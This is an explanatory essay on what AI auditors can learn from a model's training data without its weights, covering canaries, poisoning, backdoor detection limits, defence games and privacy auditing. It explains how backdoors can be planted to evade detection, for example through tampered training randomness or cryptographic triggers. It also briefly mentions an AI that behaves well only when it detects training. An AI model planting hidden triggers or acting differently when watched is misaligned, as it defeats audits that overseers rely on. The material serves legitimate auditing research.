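# What an Auditor Can Learn from Knowing a Model's Training Data but Not Its Weights

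## What does an auditor know who knows the training data but not the weights?

An AI audit is a structured examination of a model, often by someone outside the company that built it, to find out whether the model behaves as it should. What auditors can establish depends on what the developer lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor also gets some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. With white-box access, the auditor sees everything inside the model. With "outside-the-box" access, the auditor gets information about how the developer made the model and uses it.

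Training data belongs to outside-the-box access. It is a separate grant from a view of the internals: as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, an auditor with white-box access typically does not get the training data. The opposite arrangement is possible too. An auditor may know the data well, or even supply some of it, and never see the inside of the model. (Some of the literature uses the word "data" for something else. When Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, weigh access, data and compute against each other, their "data" is the number of queries the auditor can make.)

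Suppose an online shop fine-tunes a general-purpose language model, which means training it further for a narrower job. The training data is 50,000 past conversations in which the shop's staff answered customers' questions about refunds and deliveries. The shop gives the auditor a copy of these conversations and an account for chatting with the fine-tuned model, but keeps the model's weights on its own servers.

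The 50,000 conversations are the training set. The training distribution is the process that produced them, described as probabilities. Customers write in with different problems at different rates, and staff reply in different ways. The training set is one draw from that distribution, and in another year the shop would have collected a different 50,000 conversations. The weights are the learned numbers that determine the model's outputs. The chat account gives the auditor query access, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines as the ability to send queries to a trained model and obtain its predictions or generations.

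It helps to see where the data enters. In the fine-tuning that Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, describe, each example has an input x (here the instructions and the customer's message) and a target reply y, cut into word pieces y₁ to y_T. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss

L(θ; x, y) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

so the model comes to give a higher probability to each piece of the staff member's reply, given the customer's message and the reply so far. The auditor knows every x and every y, and does not know θ. If the interface returns the probability of each piece of a chosen reply, the auditor can still compute the loss on any conversation. If it returns only text, the auditor has to estimate from samples.

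The conversations are also only the last part of the training data. Earlier training on other text had already shaped the general-purpose model's weights, and this auditor has not seen that text.

### Examples and faults that people plant on purpose

Much of the research on such audits relies on putting something known into the training data and testing for its effect. For instance, an auditor can insert a canary, which is a training example that usually has random content. The shop's auditor might invent a customer with a random four-digit order code and later check whether the model can produce the code.

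A poisoned example is one that somebody inserts into the training data to give the model a chosen behaviour. One such behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The shop's model might approve any refund when the message contains the words "blue heron". Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or ordinary users would set it off and become suspicious.

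A planted model, often called a "model organism" in the literature, is one that researchers train to have a known fault so that they can test auditing methods on it. In an auditing game, one team plants the fault and another tries to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (2026) also requires that the planted model not disclose the fault when asked, because a model that does so is a poor stand-in for one with a concealed fault.

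### Grades of data knowledge

Researchers who study membership inference, which means deciding from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data, have for years graded how much people know about that data. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018) separated people with no special knowledge, people with statistics about the population behind the data, and people who hold part of the real data. Such scales tend to leave out people who have the complete training set because, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) explains, they have no membership left to infer. An auditor has questions other than membership, so a scale for auditors also includes knowledge of the complete set.

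The least detailed knowledge an auditor can have is a general description of the data, which is roughly what the public gets by law. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers of general-purpose models must name their main datasets and list the top tenth of scraped web domains by volume, but need not disclose the exact mix or the individual works. California's Civil Code section 3111 requires a "high-level summary". xAI is challenging that law in court; Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported in late November that the duty remained in force while the appeal was undecided. A description helps an auditor choose what to test. If the shop says that all its conversations are in English and end in March, the auditor will want to test the model in Spanish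 and on products that went on sale in April.

A random sample lets the auditor estimate, within a margin of error, how often customers ask about refunds and how often staff broke the refund policy. It also supplies realistic test inputs, and the auditor can train an imitation of the model on it and study that. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (2024) measures how much someone knows about the distribution by the size of their sample. But a sample can easily miss rare items. Suppose ten of the 50,000 conversations are poisoned and the auditor reads a random thousand. Each poisoned conversation has a 2 percent chance of being read, so the chance that the auditor sees none is about 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent.

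Developers may also give auditors partial access to the training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of disclosure for outside evaluators. The fullest level includes the proportions of the dataset, an account of how the company selected and filtered it, and controlled querying of the data itself.

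An auditor with the complete training set can search all of it instead of sampling. The auditor can find all ten poisoned conversations, if they can recognise them, and can also confirm that something is absent, for example that no conversation mentions a blue heron. But these findings describe only the data. Training fits one set of weights to all the conversations together, and the auditor can't tell from the loss formula which conversations the finished model can repeat or what rule it learned from them.

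The power to insert examples by coin flip addresses part of that gap. In the design that *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) sets out, the auditor prepares a number of canaries and flips a fair coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training set. After training, the auditor scores every canary using the model, guesses that the highest scorers were in and the lowest were out, and compares the guesses with the coins. The canaries that stayed out are a fair comparison group, since only the coin separates them from the ones that went in. An auditor who merely holds the complete set has to find a comparison group elsewhere and hope that it does not differ in some other way. (The same guesses can also put a lower bound on privacy leakage in the sense of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single example may change a model.)

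*The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early statement of the method, has the auditor insert canaries into the training data of a separate test model with the same setup as the final one. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) argues for inserting them in the training run that produces the final model, so that the audit measures the model people will use.

The highest grade of knowledge is knowing the program that generated the data, which in practice means the data is synthetic. Suppose the shop had no past conversations and wrote a program to make them up. The program picks a product and a number of days since purchase, and writes staff replies that approve refunds up to day 30. One conversation in 10,000 concerns a gift card, which follows a different rule. An auditor who has this program knows the right answer to every question it can produce, knows that the training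 set held about five gift-card conversations, and can generate thousands more to test the model on. An auditor with only a random sample of a thousand conversations would see no gift cards about 90 percent of the time. No such program exists for real customers, so an auditor can learn about their distribution only from samples.

The grades roughly rank how much an auditor can find out, but a higher grade does not always include the ones below it. For example, a customer who flips a coin before sending the shop an invented complaint has inserted a canary without seeing any other conversation.

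### Four kinds of verdict

An auditor can make different kinds of claims about a model, and evidence that is ample for one may be nearly useless for another.

The easiest verdict to support is that a fault exists. If the shop's model promises a refund that the policy forbids, the transcript proves it. The auditor needs only query access to get that transcript, and knowing the training data only helps them choose what to ask.

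A separate question is how often the fault occurs, and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) argues that this is the critical question for a deployed system. The auditor can answer it by putting an upper bound on the average failure rate. Suppose the auditor sends n randomly drawn customer messages and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 messages without a failure support the statement, with 95 percent confidence, that the model fails on fewer than one message in a thousand. A random sample of the data is useful here because the bound holds for messages from the distribution that the auditor drew from. It no longer applies if customers start writing about other things. A language model may also answer the same message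 differently each time, so a message that passed once may fail later. The bound covers this only if the model runs in testing with the same randomness as in use.

Queries alone cannot show that no input triggers a fault, which is probably the assurance the public wants most. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word messages, and Casper and colleagues observe that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers an evaluator who makes m queries, each with probability ε of containing a particular context. If m times ε is small, the evaluator will probably never encounter that context. For example, if a trigger phrase occurs in one message in a million, the 3,000 clean messages from the last paragraph had a 99.7 percent chance of missing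 it. The same paper also covers backdoors that evaluators with limited computing power cannot detect unless they hold a secret key. Knowing the training data narrows the search, because anyone who plants a trigger through the conversations has to leave traces in them, but a shorter list of suspected triggers does not prove that the list is complete.

Finally, an auditor may want to attribute a behaviour to particular data. If the model grants refunds after 60 days and 40 of the conversations show staff doing the same, the auditor may want to know whether those 40 caused it. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) phrases the underlying question as "what if this data source did not exist?" The direct way to answer is to remove the 40 conversations, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away, which is how *DATE-LM* (2025) checks methods that trace behaviour to data. An auditor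 without the weights needs the shop's help for this, or the means to repeat the training. Examples inserted by coin flip are the exception, because the auditor can compare those included with those left out of the original run. Removing the 40 conversations may also change little even if they helped cause the behaviour, because another hundred could teach the same habit.

### Error rates, power and AUC

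Auditors use hypothesis tests to reach conclusions about averages and inserted examples. The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and rejects it only if the observations would be very unlikely if it were true. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each of ten canaries is inserted into the training data, and the auditor guesses the results from the model's outputs. The null hypothesis is that the outputs don't depend on the coin flips. If that is true, each guess has a one-half chance of being right, whatever scoring method the auditor uses. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses, 11 have nine or more right. An auditor who reports an effect after nine or more right guesses will therefore raise a false alarm 1.1 percent of the time when the null hypothesis is true.

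That figure is the test's false positive rate. Its true positive rate, usually called statistical power, is the share of real cases that it flags. Suppose the model retains enough for each guess to be right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The auditor will then get nine or more of the ten guesses right only 38 percent of the time, so a negative result from ten canaries is weak evidence that the model retained nothing. With 40 canaries and a threshold of 28 right guesses, the false positive rate is 0.8 percent and the power is 96 percent.

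Many audits produce a score for each case instead of a single yes or no. Suppose four canaries that went into training score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four that stayed out score 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the auditor flags every score of 6 or more, the true positive rate is three in four and the false positive rate is one in four. If the auditor flags only scores above 8, the rates fall to one in four and zero. AUC summarizes the results across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random real case scores higher than a random clean one. Here the canary that went into training scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

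AUC can make a test look better than it is, because it averages over all false positive rates, including rates above 50 percent, at which the test is of no practical use. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives this warning, and *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) repeats it. The 2021 paper recommends reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1 percent. The shop example shows why the rate needs to be so low. Suppose a detector of poisoned conversations has a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. Run over the whole training set, it flags nine of the ten poisoned conversations and about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the conversations it flags are poisoned.

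An auditor can also produce a false finding by choosing the threshold after seeing the results, or by running many tests and reporting only the one that gave a positive result. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) guards against both by fixing the threshold on one part of the measurements before evaluating on another, and by splitting a total error allowance of 5 percent across five canaries, 1 percent each. Stricter tests have less power. If the auditor with ten canaries requires all ten guesses to be right, the false positive rate drops to about 0.1 percent, but the power drops from 38 percent to 11 percent.

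## What does knowing the distribution settle in principle?

Suppose the shop's auditor knows the exact distribution of customer messages and can sample from it without limit. Real auditors know less, so they cannot establish anything that this auditor can't with queries.

Sampling settles the average failure rate, since the 3/n bound after n clean draws applies to exactly this distribution. The same calculation gives the number of draws needed to find a fault. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* shows that if a fraction ε of messages triggers the fault, an auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε draws to see it at least once with probability 1 − η. At 95 percent confidence this is about 3/ε, so a trigger that occurs in one message in a million takes three million draws, and one that occurs in one message in a trillion takes three trillion, or about 95 years at a thousand messages a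 second.

### Inputs that almost never come up

A fault on one message in a trillion barely changes a model's average performance, but people choose what they send and can trigger the fault deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on random applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a way to get any application approved by altering a few bits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants. Random tests miss the backdoor because honest applications almost never contain the right alteration, even though every application from someone who buys the service does.

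Inputs can also shift without any malice. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers tested it on data with very little snow, and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. The paper also derives how wrong an evaluator can be in such a case. Let triggers have probability ε in testing and δ in use, and let a trigger raise the expected loss by L, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the evaluator uses to turn m random test results into an estimate of the loss in use, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

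(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

A safe model and an unsafe one can give identical outputs on every input that isn't a trigger, so an evaluator who never meets a trigger has to give both models the same estimate, which is wrong for at least one of them. If ε is one in a million, m is 3,000, half the inputs in use are triggers and L is 1, the error is at least 0.12.

When the triggers are scattered at random over the possible inputs, choosing queries cleverly does not help, because each new query has the same chance ε of hitting one. To do better, the auditor needs some information about where the triggers are, and the obvious place to look for it is the training data.

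### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that even an auditor with the complete training set cannot, in general, find the poisoned examples used to plant a trigger by looking for odd ones. Without assumptions about the structure of the data, they say, a planted trigger can't be distinguished from a feature that was already there.

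Their examples come from image recognition. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result is more likely to answer "cat" when somebody adds a hat to a picture of something else. This is a working backdoor, but each altered picture shows a cat in a hat with the correct label, so someone could have produced the same dataset honestly by photographing cats in hats. Another example uses unaltered data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a small tennis ball to an unrelated picture can be enough to make a model answer "tennis ball". Most definitions would count this as a backdoor, although there was no attacker.

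The honest photographer could produce a dataset identical to the attacker's hat dataset. A detector that reads only the dataset would have to give both the same verdict, so it would be wrong about one of them. The datasets differ only in how they came about, which the pictures don't show. The shop's auditor could face the same problem. If 40 conversations show staff approving late refunds for customers who mention that they are nurses, somebody may have planted the conversations, or the staff may have favored nurses.

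Statisticians have methods with guarantees for finding corrupted data, but these rely on knowing the shape of the clean data, for example that it follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs or customer messages, so defences against backdoors have to assume something else. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four assumptions in existing defences.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
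| --- | --- |
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a network's internal representation | An attacker who knows about the defence can design examples that do not separate |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size | An attacker can use a trigger of another form that is still hard to notice, such as the hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Suitably built poisoned examples with correct labels can violate this |
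| The features that the model needs each appear in more examples than the attacker can alter | Many useful features of real data appear in only a few examples |

Only the last of the four assumptions yields a certificate against every attack within a given budget, and that budget has to be very small or the model loses too much accuracy.

Khaddaj and colleagues then make their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They argue that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the weaker one. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's performance on such examples. They tested eight attack settings on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. To estimate strengths, they trained 100,000 models per setting, each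 on a random part of the data. Without a defence, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 11 and 76 percent. After they removed the examples their method scored highest and retrained, it was between 83 and 85 percent in every setting, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two or three percentage points.

The assumption failed at first in one setting, where 5 percent of the examples were poisoned. Half of the dataset already contained so many triggers that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30 percent of the dataset at a time fixed this, but the researchers could see that something had gone wrong because they knew which examples were poisoned, and an auditor would not have known that.

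I think the new question is still useful to an auditor, because anyone can exploit a tennis ball that occurs naturally in the training data as easily as one that was planted there.

### Knowing the clean distribution exactly

The auditor at the start of this section knows the clean distribution, which is more than Khaddaj and colleagues allow. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) considers a detector that also knows the exact distribution P₀ of clean examples and has the complete training set. The attacker may have replaced a fraction γ of the examples with draws from another distribution, P_b. The paper even requires P_b to be very different from P₀, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β between them for some small β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that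 never overlap.

Even under these conditions, if there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than chance against some pair of distributions. Suppose, for example, that the clean process is equally likely to produce any of K different conversations, where K is enormous. The attacker secretly selects one in a thousand of them and draws every poisoned conversation from that selection. The two distributions are then at distance 0.999. Yet the clean process could have produced any of the poisoned conversations, so an auditor who does not know the selection cannot tell the two distributions apart unless the same conversation appears twice, which almost certainly won't happen if K is large enough.

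When the number of possible examples, K, is finite, a detector that works against all attackers can exist only if the training set grows roughly with the square root of βK. For β = 0.001 and an error probability of 10 percent, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a dataset of small handwritten digits like MNIST would need at least 10⁹⁴² examples. They also prove that detection is possible when K is small enough. If there are only ten possible examples and the attacker has replaced a tenth of the data, their formula guarantees an error below 10 percent with a training set of about 27,000 examples.

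Knowing what the attacker would do also helps. If the auditor in the example knew which conversations the attacker had selected, they could count them and would soon notice there were too many. Practical detectors look for particular kinds of attack, so they can succeed for the same reason.

The weights would not help with this problem. Training computes the weights from the data, so an auditor who has the data and the training program can run the training and learn anything about the poisoning that they could have learned from the weights. Pichler and colleagues' proof uses the fact that a detector with the dataset can always do at least as well as one with only the trained network. The argument assumes that the attacker tampered with only the data.

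### A game with a random trigger

An auditor may only need to decide whether a particular message is a trigger when it arrives, rather than whether the model has a backdoor anywhere. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this narrower problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models in the game answer 0 or 1, which could mean "refuse" or "approve", and both players know the class F of functions that a model might compute.

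1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender gets f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender also gets a full description of the function and can draw random inputs from D together with that function's answers. They then accept the input or reject it as a trigger.

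The defender's confidence is the probability that they win against the best attacker.

The attacker has a lot of freedom, including the choice of distribution, but cannot choose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues explain that otherwise planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. The attacker must also choose f before seeing x*, and one of their examples shows why. Let F contain the functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all the others, and let D be uniform. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could pick the f whose single 1 is at x*, then in effect remove the backdoor by picking an f* whose 1 is at a random other place. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, and could only guess. When f is chosen first, its 1 is almost certainly somewhere other than x*. The attacker then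 has to choose the f* whose 1 is at x*, and the defender catches this by checking whether the function answers 1 on the suspect input.

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible F is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. A class of functions shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling the inputs with 0s and 1s, the class contains a function that labels them that way. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The rules "approve if the purchase was at most t days ago", one for each t, have VC dimension 1, because they can label any single purchase either way but can't approve the older of two purchases while refusing the newer one. The rules "approve if the purchase was between a and b days ago" have VC dimension 2, because they can label two purchases in all four ways but can't approve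 the oldest and newest of three while refusing the middle one.

Flexibility helps the attacker because it lets them change one answer without changing others. Suppose the clean rule approves refunds up to day 30 and the trigger is a request on day 20. If the rule must have the form "at most t days", the attacker can flip that answer only by moving the limit below 20, which also flips the answers for days 21 to 30. If more than a fraction ε of requests fall on those days, the game doesn't allow the attack.

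Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension d, the best confidence a defender can have is

1 − Θ(dε),

or one half if that is larger. The Θ means that the formula is exact up to a constant factor. Defence becomes reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d, and the defender has no limit on computing time in this theorem.

### The learn-and-vote defence

In the proof, the defender learns the function again from examples and checks whether the new version matches the suspect model on the suspect input. The defender draws m − 1 random inputs, records the suspect model's answers to them, and gives both to a prediction algorithm, which predicts the answer on the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh draws and takes the majority prediction. If it differs from the suspect model's answer, the defender rejects the input.

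The rules give the defender a full description of the function, but this method doesn't use it. The method needs the input distribution, query access and the class F. It doesn't need the correct answers, because all the labels come from the suspect model. An auditor without the weights can therefore achieve the theorem's guarantee, given enough computing power.

For any class of VC dimension d, some prediction algorithm errs on a new random input with probability at most d/m. If the defender has the clean function, each vote is wrong with probability at most d/m on average, so the probability that more than half of the votes are wrong is at most 2d/m.

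If the defender has the backdoored function, a vote can go wrong in two ways. First, the draws may include an input on which f and f* differ, which misleads the algorithm. Each draw does so with probability at most ε, so taking m to be about 1/(5ε) keeps the chance at or below one fifth per vote. With r votes, the chance that a quarter of them go wrong this way is at most e^(−r/200), which is about 0.1 percent for 1,400 votes. Second, the algorithm may fail on x* despite having correct data. The chance that this makes a quarter of the votes go wrong is at most 4d/m. The proof needs the trigger x* to be random here, because the algorithm's guarantee is an average over random inputs, and an attacker who could choose x* would choose an input on which the algorithm fails.

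The fair coin makes the total error the average of 2d/m and 4d/m, which is 3d/m, plus a term that shrinks as the number of votes grows. Suppose d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶. Then m is about 200,000 and the bound is 3,000/200,000, or 1.5 percent. With 1,400 votes, the defender needs about 280 million answers from the model to check a single input. If ε = 10⁻⁴, m is only about 2,000 and the bound is 150 percent, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. That defence may still work there, since the attack in the other half of the proof only guarantees that the defender errs at least ½(d − 1)ε of the time, or about 5 percent. The best possible confidence is therefore between 50 and 95 percent.

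The bound is much weaker for neural networks, because a network's VC dimension is usually at least on the order of its number of weights. If d is a billion, the bound is better than chance only if the attacker changes fewer than about three answers in 100 billion.

Christiano and colleagues also describe an alternative that avoids learning from scratch. The defender picks a random function from the neighbourhood of the suspect one and checks whether the two agree on the suspect input. The guarantee is nearly as good, with an extra logarithmic factor. The researchers hope a practical version could sample networks with slightly different weights, which would require access to the weights.

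They acknowledge that the game differs from the problem that interests them most, an AI system that cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. That trigger would arise from the training itself rather than from a random draw, so a defender who relearns the function by a similar process might reproduce the behaviour.

### Limits on computing time

The prediction algorithm behind the theorem takes exponential time, so the next question is what a defender can do in a realistic amount of time. Computer scientists usually take this to mean polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

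Every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided that ε is small enough. A class is efficiently PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find a function that, with high probability, is right on almost all inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove the result by replacing the slow algorithm with this one and applying the same voting argument. The converse is false in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. In that model, they construct a class that can't be learned efficiently but is trivial to defend, because any two of its functions disagree on about half of all inputs and so the attacker has no valid f* to choose.

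By contrast, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can express any computation of reasonable length. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and of efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its text does not show which of several equivalent programs it came from. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change the answer on one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs, and no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even with access to the complete program.

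A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game, because ε is 2⁻ⁿ and the VC dimension of such circuits grows only polynomially in n. The model's answers contain enough information to expose the trigger, and the obstacle is the computation needed to extract it.

### Tasks with a known structure

Knowing something about what the right answers look like helps an auditor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that an auditor with this knowledge can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, using only queries.

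Suppose the correct refund is close to a linear function of a few features of the order, such as its price and age. The shop's model is right about most orders, but an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for one order. The auditor picks two other orders at random so that all three lie on a straight line, asks the model about those two, and extrapolates from its answers to estimate the refund for the suspect order. The auditor repeats this with new pairs and takes the median estimate. The pairs are chosen so that each order, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random order, so the model is probably right about both. The attacker can't prevent this without making the model wrong on many ordinary orders, which the auditor would notice in a simple accuracy test.

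The number of queries stays the same as the number of features grows, but the errors get larger. In the basic version, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs for the checked answer on the suspect input to be accurate to within δ, where n is the number of features. With ten features, if the model's refunds are normally right to within five cents, the checked refund is right to within ten dollars. The paper improves on this for cases where the noise in the true answers is harmless, and gives similar methods for polynomials and some classes of yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

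This attacker can choose any trigger, which Christiano and colleagues had to forbid. But the attacker does not choose the distribution, and the auditor has to know that it belongs to a suitable family. So knowing the distribution can let an auditor do what might have seemed to require the weights. The 2024 paper also shows that no method of this kind can work for every distribution. The examples are all simple mathematical functions on inputs with a known distribution, and nobody has shown that the right replies to customers have a similar structure.

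A cruder method is to add random noise to several copies of the input and average the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper that this neutralizes backdoors whose triggers change the input by much less than the noise does, if the true answers vary smoothly with the input. This method also requires only the ability to query the model. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can choose a trigger that changes the input more, and adding enough noise to stop every such attacker might make the model useless.

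### What the weights would add

Some models take much less computation to defend if the defender can see inside them. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues give a defence for trees on uniformly random inputs that uses only the leaf the suspect input reaches. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the defender rejects an input if no more than one input in 100,000 reaches its leaf. On a clean tree, at most 1 percent of inputs reach such leaves, so false alarms are rare. An attacker who may change only one answer in ten billion almost always has to put the trigger in a leaf that small, since a bigger leaf would change too many other answers. The check takes one evaluation of the tree and no random examples. An auditor with query access could also defend such trees in polynomial time,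 but would have to learn the tree first.

The weights also matter for the more widely applicable of the two kinds of backdoor in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues. Assuming one-way functions exist, they prove that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model such that nobody limited to queries and polynomial time can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Whoever holds the secret key can alter any input slightly and get the output they want. The construction isn't designed to hide the added mechanism from someone who reads the network, so an auditor with the weights might notice it, but they still couldn't find an input that triggers it without the key.

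Their other result covers auditors who have both the weights and the training data. For certain networks with one hidden layer of random features, and assuming that some well-studied lattice problems are hard, no polynomial-time test can tell the backdoored network from a clean one. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that this guarantee is strictly stronger than one against auditors who can only query the model, because an auditor with the weights and data can run those query tests too. The trainer uses the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an auditor who inspects the data will find nothing wrong with it.

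*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) objects that this theorem needs weights from a known random distribution, which ordinary pre-trained models do not have. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also report that people without the key to the theorem's backdoor can efficiently find adversarial inputs stronger than those the key provides.

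Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's own theorem, from July 2026, extends to deep networks and drops the limit on the auditor's computing time. It covers networks that take whole-number inputs, begin with a fixed random layer that compresses them, and have later layers that neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences. A trainer can plant a backdoor in any such network so that tests of the finished weights can distinguish them from honestly trained ones only slightly better than chance, and less well the more the first layer compresses. The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and produce a very different one to which the network gives nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one else can find such pairs in polynomial time.

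A backdoor can leave no trace in the weights because honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, and the malicious trainer merely knows where some of them are. An auditor can therefore conclude that the network has this weakness without running any test. The weights don't show whether somebody knows how to exploit it, which is a fact about the trainer.

So missing weights account for only some of the limits. Without the weights, an auditor has to use many queries where inspecting them might be enough, and can't see mechanisms that the trainer did not try to disguise. But even with the weights, the auditor could not identify which features of a dataset somebody planted. Access to them also would not improve the best possible confidence in the random-trigger game, whose rules already provide them, or give an efficient defence for general circuits if the cryptographic assumptions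 hold.

Information about how the model was trained could help with some of these cases. Christiano and colleagues note that in their construction for circuits, a defender who had a secret key used by the attacker could easily detect the trigger. They suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might similarly expose a trigger hidden in the finished model. Against trainers who tamper with the random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client either supply those numbers or require proof that they are genuine, and also require proof that the trainer ran the agreed program.

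## How do planted examples measure a model's privacy leakage?

Queries can show how much a model reveals about its training examples, even though they can't rule out a hidden trigger. This matters to the shop's customers, because their messages contain addresses, order numbers and sometimes medical reasons for a return. Privacy researchers define leakage by what changes when one example is added to or removed from the training data, and an auditor who can insert canaries can make that addition or removal.

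### Differential privacy and training with noise

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different models. Let A be a training program, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single example. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

One customer's conversation can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ, often around 10⁻⁵. An outcome can be anything about the finished model, such as whether it completes the customer's order code correctly. If δ is zero, someone who starts with even odds can guess whether a conversation was in the training data with at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) accuracy, which is 52 percent for ε = 0.1, 88 percent for ε = 2 and 99.97 percent for ε = 8. This limit holds even for someone who knows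 all the other conversations.

The standard way to achieve this is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes each example's gradient (the change in the weights that would reduce its loss), and moves the weights by the average. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so that no example can move the weights far. It then adds random noise from a bell curve, which hides most of what any one example contributed.

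A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε based on the amount of noise and the number of steps. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) note in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that adding up the leakage of all the steps gives an ε far above 10,000 for an accurate network, while more careful proofs give less than 10 for the same training. More noise lowers ε but makes the model less accurate, so developers have an incentive to accept a large ε.

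### Turning a test into a lower bound

The definition holds for every set of outcomes, so the auditor can pick a convenient one. Let D include a canary and D′ leave it out, and let O be all the models for which the auditor's test reports that the canary was included. The probability on the left of the formula is then the test's true positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false positive rate (FPR). Rearranging gives

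ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

The test can rely on queries alone, because the definition covers anything that anyone can compute from the model.

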